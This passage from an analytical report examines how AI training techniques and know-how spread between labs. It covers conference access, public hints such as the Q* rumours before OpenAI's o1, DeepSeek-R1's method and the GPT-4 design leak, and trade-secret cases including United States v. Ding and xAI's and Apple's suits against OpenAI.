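This kind of contact depends on being able to travel. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because it takes him so long to get an American visa. Chinese researchers may face delays in entering the United States and, at some companies, need official approval to leave China.

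In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly seemed about to shut many of them out altogether. On 23 March, the organizers published a handbook that linked to a US government sanctions search tool, and wrote that they could not review or publish papers from the institutions it covered. These included Huawei and SenseTime, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The previous rule had barred only those on the US Treasury's list of "specially designated nationals", which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers.

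Researchers in several countries protested, and some refused to review papers. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technical professionals, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund trips to NeurIPS. It would also stop counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that the organizers withdrew the policy soon afterwards, on the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologized and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The current rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only listed parties and those who represent or are affiliated with them.

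The ban lasted four days, but CAST did not change its position. In April, a Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. Contact was already shrinking for other reasons. Mengye Ren of New York University, one of the 2025 organizers, said American researchers now worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019.

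This year's main conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so researchers can attend without an American visa. But attendees at one site will not run into those at the others.

A follower outside California is therefore held back less by a lack of published knowledge than by a lack of acquaintances. A researcher in San Francisco can have dinner with a friend from a rival lab any week, while one in Paris or Beijing has to rely on a few conferences, phone calls and what new colleagues bring with them. Baruffaldi and Poege found that conferences help least those who lack other connections.

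The loss does not seem decisive. Moonshot AI works in Beijing, yet its best model is closer to the best closed models than Amazon's is, even though Amazon's staff can meet people from the frontier labs far more easily. Moonshot may have made up for the missing conversations through hiring, distillation or its own research. Or the conversations may mostly concern small fixes, as von Hippel's model predicts, which a capable team can find without help.

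## Public hints, leaks and the knowledge that something works

A follower without friends at a frontier lab can still learn from what the lab reveals in public. Labs want customers, investors and possible recruits to know about their successes, and competitors read the same announcements.

### How a hint helps

In the hypothetical search through forty candidate changes, the follower benefited from knowing that a rival had succeeded and from a remark that shortened the list. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the first benefit to the four-minute mile, a barrier Roger Bannister broke in 1954.

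A remark can shorten the list of methods a competitor has to consider without describing the one that was used. If a lab lets slip that its new model is a single network, a competitor can drop every plan that needs several networks working together.

| Kind of hint | Example | What outsiders could learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by staff | Noam Brown, known for his poker programs, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and wrote that he wanted to make such methods general, even if a model then took 1,000 times as long to answer | The direction of the research | Staff post about hopes as well as results |
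| Leaks to the press | The name and early results of a secret OpenAI project, in November 2023 | That something new works | The source or the reporter may misunderstand it |
| Job advertisements | A lab looks for people to write maths problems that a computer can mark (an invented case) | Where the lab is spending money | The lab may be hiring for an idea that fails |
| Vague technical reports | OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the model's size and design, but revealed that OpenAI had predicted part of its performance from models with at most a thousandth of the computing | That small experiments can be a reliable guide | The method is missing |
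| A product's behaviour | A model pauses for a minute before it answers a hard question | That extra time improves the answer | Several methods can produce the same behaviour |

A product's behaviour is the hardest of these to fake, because anyone with an account can test it.

### From Q* to o1

The best-documented case is the reasoning model. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a powerful discovery shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman (*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023). With enough computing power, a model from a project called Q* could solve maths problems at the level of a schoolchild. One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's chief technology officer had acknowledged the project in a memo to staff (Hetzner, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned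 the board about an AI breakthrough*, 2023). However, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* cites a source who told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

Outsiders now had a name, a modest result and a remark about computing power. Two days later, *The Q\* hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023) used these to suggest a possible method. The name recalled Q, the expected value of an action in reinforcement learning, and A*, a well-known search algorithm. Lambert guessed that OpenAI's model branched out into many lines of reasoning, that a second model scored each step, and that OpenAI trained the first model on the scores. The guess was reasonable because OpenAI had published a paper that May in which scoring each step worked better than scoring only the final answer.

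The project later became known as Strawberry, according to *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. In August 2024, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries, which suggested that a release was near but did not reveal the method.

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a chain of thought, a text in which it works through a problem before answering. Accuracy rose with both more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, up from 12% for OpenAI's previous model.

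OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples. In the product it showed users only a summary, partly for "competitive advantage". It still charged developers for the hidden text, which Willison complained about in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Developers could therefore tell from their bills how much the model had written, but they couldn't read it.

Buck Shlegeris counts the ten months between the Q* report and o1's release as time in which OpenAI kept the model secret. No follower released a comparable model in those months. DeepSeek then released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 (*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*), only about ten weeks after o1. This suggests that a public demonstration with test scores helps followers far more than a rumour does. But followers' ordinary models also improved during the ten months before the release,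 and a better starting model is easier to teach to reason, so the release may not fully explain DeepSeek's speed.

### What outsiders got wrong

In the autumn of 2024, many researchers tried to work out how OpenAI had trained o1. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, treated the question like a detective story. They drew their clues from OpenAI's announcement, published research, conversations with experts and rumours on social media, and they named four suspects:

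- Guess and check: the model tries a problem many times, and the developer trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer.
- Process rewards: a second model scores each step of the reasoning.
- Search: the model explores a tree of possible steps, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores moves in chess.
- Learning to correct: the developer trains the model on failed attempts followed by successful corrections.

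Many people favoured search or process rewards. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that interviewed o1's researchers on its podcast, presented their work in terms of AlphaGo, which searches through moves in the game of Go. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 plan for reproducing o1, gave a central role to search and to rewards that guide it along the way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that others thought OpenAI had trained o1 on reasoning written by people. An OpenAI researcher had contradicted this in a video that Rush and Ritter quote, saying that the model did even better when it learned from its own chains of thought.

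Lambert gave up his theory in December. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that OpenAI's messages had led people to believe in search, and that plain reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could explain everything. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. A reader replied that he had concluded from the same announcement that o1 did not use search, because OpenAI had called it a model, not a system, and each published example was one continuous text. The right answer had been public, along with several wrong ones. On the day of the release, the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei had advised people to use reinforcement learning to train models to produce better chains of thought.

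*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published on 20 January 2025, described a method close to the simplest suspect. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An extra reward encourages the model to write its reasoning in the required format, but nobody scores the individual steps.

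With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches. Rush and Ritter had said they knew of no evidence that guess and check could teach a model to do this, and had counted that against the method.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried process rewards and tree search, but gave up on both. They might not have spent time on either if OpenAI had published its method. The rumours may not have led them to try these methods, because both were already popular in published research.

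### How independent was DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's researchers credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve answers by lengthening the chain of thought. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, congratulated the DeepSeek researchers in a post that January and wrote that they had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

DeepSeek knew from o1 that reinforcement learning could produce long and useful reasoning, but it still had to find a recipe. It was well prepared, because it had published its reinforcement learning method, which compares answers within a group, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. The R1 paper names Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo as the researchers who showed that rewarding only final answers leads to long chains of thought, but it doesn't give a date. If they did this before September 2024, DeepSeek needed OpenAI's hint much less than the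 timeline suggests.

Another possibility is that DeepSeek trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, as some people at OpenAI suspected. In their replies to referees for the journal Nature, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out such training, but thought other labs' replications had shown that the recipe was good enough without it.

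The same article puts the cost of turning DeepSeek's existing base model into R1 at $294,000. Any large AI company could have afforded that in 2023, so most of them lacked the recipe, the confidence to look for it or a good enough base model. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* notes that Moonshot AI published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek. The idea was therefore probably within reach of any capable team that knew it was worth trying.

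Anthropic may have been even faster. Epoch AI's newsletter repeats hearsay, which its author did not find implausible, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If it is true, Anthropic had almost certainly been working on something similar already, because two weeks is hardly enough to build the training software. Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025.

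### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

We can better estimate what a hint leaves out in the case of AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind later published the whole method. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. In November 2020, DeepMind won CASP14, a contest in which teams predict structures that the organizers have not yet made public. Its predictions were so accurate that many scientists considered the main problem solved.

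DeepMind did not publish its paper until 15 July 2021. Until then, outsiders knew only the outlines of the design, by Epoch AI's account:

- The system starts from a comparison of the protein with related ones in other species.
- It uses attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer, to relate parts of this data to each other.
- Its last part produces a structure in three dimensions and treats a rotated protein as the same protein.
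- DeepMind trained all the parts together, from the raw comparison to the finished structure.

Outsiders didn't know the exact architecture, what errors DeepMind penalized during training, or the tricks that made the training work.

A team in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used these clues to design its own system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's paper, about seven months after the contest. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold reached an average TM-score of 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. A perfect match scores 100%, so RoseTTAFold fell short by about twice as much as AlphaFold 2. Both scores are approximate because Epoch AI read them off a chart.

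Some of the gap may come from computing power rather than missing knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing as AlphaFold 2, although the estimate depends heavily on how efficiently the chips ran. But after DeepMind published its paper and code, a group led from Columbia University used them to retrain the system from scratch, as OpenFold, and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

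Baker's team had also worked on protein structure for more than twenty years and had come second in the same contest. A less experienced group would have learned much less from the four clues.

### The leak of GPT-4's design

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but kept its design secret. That summer, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each. In such a model, a small routing network sends each piece of text to only a few of the parts, so the developer can make the model much larger without a proportional increase in the computation for each answer. OpenAI never confirmed the design, but Alex Irpan (2024), an AI researcher, describes it as the broad consensus.

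Irpan recalls that the news was a little disappointing. Hotz dismissed mixtures of experts as "what you do when you run out of ideas", and Google had already published a well-known version, the Switch Transformer, in 2021. But the leak added evidence that the approach worked in the best model in the world.

The leak's effect on what others built is hard to see. Mistral released a mixture of experts, Mixtral, in December 2023, and DeepSeek released another, V3, a year later. The leak could have encouraged both. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B as an ordinary network a year after the leak, because it thought this would make training more stable, and switched to mixtures of experts only in 2025. The companies that switched still had to work out the hard part themselves: how to keep the routing network from overusing a few experts and neglecting the rest. DeepSeek developed its own method for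 this. The leak may have made a known idea more respectable, but there is little sign that competitors learned from it how to carry the idea out.

### Two hints from 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model is an unusually clear case of competitors having only published results to learn from. Anthropic published the model's evaluation results about a month after its staff began using it, according to Buck Shlegeris, but did not release the model at the time. Competitors could not study its behaviour or train on its answers, so they learned only that Anthropic had reached those scores.

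In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thought China might be closer to a model like Mythos than people had assumed. Moonshot had already released Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 that year, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had released new models in April and June, according to Fortune (2026). At that pace, a strong new Chinese model was likely in July whatever Anthropic had published, so the timing of K3 is weak evidence that Anthropic's publications helped Moonshot.

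Fortune reports a more practical hint than a test score: in March, the company behind Cursor, an American coding tool, acknowledged that its Composer 2 agent ran on top of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Other companies could conclude that they too might build a competitive coding agent by starting with an open-weight model, without paying to train one from scratch.

### False rumours and ideas whose time had come

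People remember Q* because it led to o1, and usually forget the rumours that led nowhere. Days after the Reuters report, an anonymous document circulated online with the claim that an OpenAI system had broken a widely used form of encryption. Nobody has substantiated the claim, but a follower who took every rumour about Q* seriously would have had to investigate it too.

A false rumour can also discourage a useful investment. Late in 2024, several news outlets reported that larger models were no longer bringing the expected gains. The research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed the reports as "noisy leaks" and pointed out that the big companies were still increasing their spending on data centres. Anyone who had cut back on computing because of the reports would have been poorly prepared for the reasoning models that followed, which need a great deal of it.

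The cases above all concern techniques that worked, so they probably make hints look more valuable than they are. A fair measurement would require someone to record hints as they appear, before anyone knows which are true, and then follow what each lab does. Nobody seems to have published such a record.

A second problem is that the fastest followers are nearly always teams that were already close. These teams are also the best able to use a hint, so their speed alone can't show how much the hint contributed. John Landy beat Bannister's time for the mile 46 days later, but he had run the distance in about four minutes and two seconds several times since 1952. He might have broken four minutes that summer anyway, so his run doesn't prove that Bannister had removed a mental barrier for other runners. Baker's laboratory and DeepSeek were also already close.

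Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. Public hints may help them choose which experiments to try first, but the developers evidently still have to run a great many.

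## Trade-secret lawsuits and prosecutions

A lab that reveals a secret publicly has no legal remedy, because the information is no longer a trade secret. If an employee copies files or passes a secret to a rival, the lab can sue and the government can prosecute. Court records from these cases contain dated logs, private messages and sworn testimony, so they are more detailed than most evidence on how techniques spread.

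### What the law protects

Two federal laws cover the main American cases. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners the right to sue in federal court. Before that, they had mostly relied on state law.

Both laws define a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A training recipe or knowledge of which approaches failed can qualify. Proper means include independent research and taking apart a product one has bought, so a lab that rediscovers a technique in these ways is not liable to the lab that had it first.

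| | Economic espionage | Theft of trade secrets | Civil lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | The owner of the secret |
| What they must show about the defendant's state of mind | Knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner | Usually, knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained or disclosed the secret improperly |
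| What a court can impose | Up to 15 years in prison per count | Up to 10 years in prison per count | Orders to stop, and damages, which the court can triple if the theft was wilful and malicious |

California's courts matter most to AI labs because so many of the labs are there. These courts tend to side with the employee when a secret is hard to separate from a person's skill. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), Hooked, a start-up whose product recommended apps, had talked to Apple about being bought. Apple instead hired several of its engineers and gave them similar work. Hooked sued and lost. The appeal court accepted that the engineers may have drawn on what they had learned at Hooked, but held that California allows this. The state does not enforce non-compete agreements, and the court said that punishing people for using their own knowledge in a new job would mean "retroactively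 imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete" (quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden in *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

The decision doesn't let people use every secret they remember. Suppose Ben, the researcher who traded fixes with Anna, takes a job at her lab. He can use his sense of when a training run is going wrong. If he types in his old lab's unpublished settings from memory, he is probably using a trade secret. If he tests a range of settings and starts near the ones he remembers, a court would struggle to decide whether he was using his own skill or his old lab's secret.

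Some states let an employer block such a move on the ground that the employee could not avoid using its secrets in a similar job. California rejects this theory, which lawyers call "inevitable disclosure". The federal law also limits it by barring courts from restricting someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

### United States v. Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

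The government counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. It treated 105 of them, about 8%, as trade secrets. These described Google's own AI chips and the machines that house them, its systems built around other companies' graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the seven categories in the indictment was a method for training a model, so the documents could have helped someone build an AI data centre but not decide what to train in it.

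Within a month of the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google's systems logged the uploads, but the company did not discover them until December 2023. That month it noticed that Ding had made a new upload from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. But he still had the earlier files, and he downloaded them to his own computer shortly before resigning. Google then learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and searched his network history. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was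 in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Google's logging did not prevent the theft but gave investigators the evidence to charge him.

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. His lawyers had argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions. He called the evidence that Ding had meant to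 benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts failed because of timing. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that it was enough for the government to show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, even if China hadn't sponsored it or received any secrets. But Ding had to have known or intended this when he committed the theft, and the charged thefts ended in April 2023. Most of the evidence about the Chinese state came from that autumn and winter: a presentation that cited national AI policy, an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo about selling to state bodies.

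Prosecutors replied that Ding had downloaded the files again in December 2023, when his interest in the state was clear. But they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. Chhabria wrote that by the end of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026), but nothing at the trial had indicated that he planned to give secrets to anyone in that government.

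On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The prison term is well below the ten-year maximum for each count but not far from the closest precedent, the 18 months Anthony Levandowski got in 2020 for taking files on self-driving cars from Google before he joined Uber. President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any of that sentence.

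The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it; and three related companies. It did not need to prove in court that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state to impose these sanctions.

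Ding's case is good evidence that one engineer could copy thousands of pages at a company with serious security and keep them for more than a year, but much weaker evidence that a follower gained from them. Prosecutors argued that the documents would let him skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer, but they did not have to prove that Zhisuan had built one. Ding worked on software for graphics chips, so he would have needed experienced chip designers to use the chip designs. He would also have needed a factory willing and able to produce the chips.

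### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

The cases brought by Elon Musk's xAI are more closely related to unpublished training techniques, but they have established far fewer facts. xAI says eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking confidential material. Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, but he denies wrongdoing.

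xAI sued Li first and soon obtained a temporary order that kept him from any role at OpenAI until xAI could confirm the deletion of all its information. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. The order protected xAI's files but weakened its next case, as the lawyer Sarah Tishler points out in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Because Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

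xAI sued OpenAI anyway, in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Her rulings therefore contain no finding about what Li or Fraiture did. xAI had alleged that several of the departing employees dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that they downloaded material while negotiating their job offers. It had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, used them or made a job conditional on them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that xAI had not pointed to "any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left at around the same time.

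xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because a company should investigate before it sues. In its next version, xAI relied on a single event, a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. He had allegedly disclosed the reinforcement learning and other post-training methods behind Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. According to xAI, OpenAI wanted these methods because it was behind in both areas.

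If the allegation is true, a technique passed between two frontier labs by word of mouth in a job interview. On 15 June 2026, Lin dismissed the case for good without deciding whether the allegation was true. She found that xAI had not plausibly shown that OpenAI knew it was hearing a trade secret. The allegation depended on a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers might have thought the label referred to Li's promise not to discuss his recruitment, or that the material was sensitive without being a trade secret.

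Lin also held that a company does not acquire a trade secret improperly by merely receiving what a job candidate volunteers. The law forbids people to acquire, disclose or use a secret improperly, and she read "acquire" as requiring an active step. Asking about a candidate's earlier work doesn't count as such a step, because it is a routine part of hiring. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

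Even after the ruling, a lab could be liable if it built a candidate's secret into its next model and had reason to know that the candidate should not have revealed it. But the former employer would have to learn of the use and prove it. In practice, a lab that asks open questions and listens faces little legal risk, but a candidate who answers too fully may face a lot. Other judges don't have to follow Lin's reading, because she is a trial judge.

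In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, a sum that leaves out part of what OpenAI spent. To win the fees, OpenAI had to persuade the court that the claim was baseless and that xAI had brought it in bad faith. OpenAI argued that it had written to xAI before the lawsuit to ask for the basis of the accusation, and that xAI had sued without answering. A million dollars is a small expense for a frontier lab, but a start-up would think hard before suing if it might have to pay that much on top of its own costs.

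### Apple and OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer hardware, not AI models, but Apple alleges most of what was missing from xAI's case. The defendants include OpenAI and a hardware start-up it had bought, as well as two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

Beck Reed Riden lists Apple's main allegations:

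- Liu kept an Apple laptop after he left, used a login fault to get into the company's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI.
- Tan asked candidates about unreleased products by their internal codenames, and told them to bring actual parts and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions.
- Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about the checks it makes when employees leave.
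- OpenAI or the start-up had a supplier use Apple's metal-finishing technique by pretending that Apple had agreed.

xAI had accused OpenAI of hearing a secret, whereas Apple accuses it of asking for specific ones and of knowing whose they were. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the allegations, and a trial is due in July 2027.

If Tan did ask for parts, the request fits what Collins called ostensive knowledge. An engineer can learn things from holding a battery or a circuit board that its designer would find hard to describe. A training technique has no physical parts, but an engineer could still show an interviewer a lot by sharing a screen with the code and graphs of a training run.

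On 27 November, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Apple of obtaining confidential plans by rehiring an engineer who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). In October, OpenAI had said that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts. Apple replied then that it had investigated and found no confidential OpenAI information.

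OpenAI also alleges that Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, then makes it hard for them to separate work files from personal ones when they leave. Almost anyone who went to a competitor would then still have some Apple files, and Apple could choose which of them to accuse. Apple calls the counterclaims a distraction and says its case is about deliberate theft, not files kept by accident. But if OpenAI is right, finding company files on a former employee's laptop would be weak evidence that the person meant to take them.

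### How an owner could prove use

If xAI's lawsuit had gone further, xAI would have needed evidence that its methods had influenced OpenAI's models. Courts have inferred such influence in older software cases. In one, a rival's program had the same odd bugs as the original, which was unlikely unless someone had copied the code.

In another, *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a former chief executive of the self-driving company WeRide allegedly used WeRide's source code to found a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed this independently in that time. The competitor also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did but most other companies did not. The judge found this evidence strong enough to issue an order against the competitor before any trial.

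Speed is much weaker evidence of copying between AI labs. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 about as quickly, but it had already published a paper describing a suitable training method. Without that paper, an expert might have told a court that ten weeks was impossibly fast. Labs often work on the same idea at the same time, and most of this work stays unpublished, so it is hard to know how much a rival had already done.

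Tishler also questions whether a plaintiff could trace a stolen file to a particular ability in a model, quoting the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as admitting that they don't fully understand how their models work. Her argument seems to combine the problem of understanding a model with that of finding out how it was trained. Researchers have trouble explaining what happens inside a trained model, but they can read the code that trained it. A lab's records would often show when a setting first appeared in that code, who added it and which experiments came before.

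A plaintiff can see such records only after the judge allows the case to proceed, which requires some evidence of wrongdoing. Even then, the records will help little if the recruit only told a colleague which experiment to try next, because the colleague would run the experiment, find that it worked and record it as the lab's own result.

### What the cases leave out

Court cases are a biased sample of how techniques spread, because copying a file leaves a record, unlike remembering an idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 secrets leave AI labs in a year, ten in copied files and 90 in people's heads. If the owners can bring a case over 30% of the copied secrets and 1% of the remembered ones, they bring about four cases, three of them over copied files. Someone judging by court records would conclude that about three quarters of secrets leave in files, when the true share is a tenth.

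The sample also over-represents careless people. Ding promoted his company on a public stage while still working for Google. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence official, told The Wire China that other cases involve similar behaviour, though not quite as blatant. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Someone who photographed a few important pages with a phone and told nobody would have been much harder to catch, and a skilled spy would presumably have done something like that.

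Lawsuits can also make theft look more common than it is. A company with a weak case may still sue, for instance to slow down a competitor or discourage other employees from leaving. OpenAI, the defendant in suits by xAI and Apple, accuses both of such motives, as a defendant would be expected to. The number of accusations therefore doesn't show how many thefts occur, since it could be too high or too low.

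These cases provide almost no proven examples of training techniques spreading. The Ding convictions concern infrastructure, Apple's allegations concern devices, and no court has decided whether Li disclosed anything. One would expect few proven examples whether training techniques travel mostly in people's heads or seldom travel this way, so the lack of cases doesn't help to decide between the two.

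### Secrets in the court file

A lawsuit could spread the secret it is meant to protect, since the owner has to tell the court what somebody took. Courts can limit this risk by sealing documents and allowing only outside lawyers and expert witnesses to see them. In criminal cases, the Economic Espionage Act requires judges to protect the owner's secrets.

The indictment in the Ding case shows how little technical detail a public filing needs. It describes one category of secrets only as design documents for the software that lets graphics chips communicate and divides work among them. It names the main components of Google's AI chip, but Google had already written publicly about most of them. The indictment is much more detailed about Google's security, so a potential thief would learn more from it than a chip designer would. It explains that the company logs file transfers, restricts the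 network access of employees who travel to certain countries, and raises an alarm when someone's login and door badge are used in different places. It also explains how Ding got around some of these measures.

Civil complaints can contain small hints. Competitors could learn from xAI's complaint that the company considered reinforcement learning and post-training to be strengths of Grok 4. A job advertisement would be about as useful to them, and they had probably guessed it already.

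The owner takes a greater risk in the confidential part of the case. Many courts require a plaintiff to identify each secret precisely, so the rival's lawyers and experts receive a list of what the owner considers most valuable. The experts promise not to reveal it, but they can't forget it, and some will later advise other companies. The rival may also demand to see the owner's code to check whether the secret was really new. Some labs may prefer not to sue over a small theft, particularly if the technique will be out of date before the trial.

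### Do lawsuits deter?

Trade-secret owners filed 1,552 cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the 2016 law took effect, according to Beck Reed Riden, citing the legal data company Lex Machina. The total covers every industry, so we can infer little from it about AI labs. Lawyers told Law360 for its article *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that AI companies are turning to such suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI is limited.

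The best-known evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit limits the spread of techniques comes from patents. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, a 2009 study of American semiconductor companies by Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, found that after hiring an inventor, companies increased their citations of the old employer's patents significantly less if that employer had a reputation for suing over patents. This was especially true when the inventor moved to a start-up.

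The result suggests that a few lawsuits can discourage many people who are never sued. But companies that fear a litigious rival may avoid citing its patents while still using the ideas, which would make the deterrent look stronger than it is. The effect on start-ups may not extend to companies like OpenAI and Meta, which can easily afford a legal fight. A patent is also public, so its owner can compare it with a rival's product. Rivals of a lab with a secret training method know that the lab has much less to compare.

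In a later study of the same industry, *More Stars Stay, but the Brightest Ones Still Leave*, Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal found that inventors were less likely to leave a litigious employer for another company in the industry, but that this deterrent was weakest for the very best inventors. If AI labs are similar, a reputation for suing would be least effective at keeping the researchers whose knowledge is most valuable to rivals.

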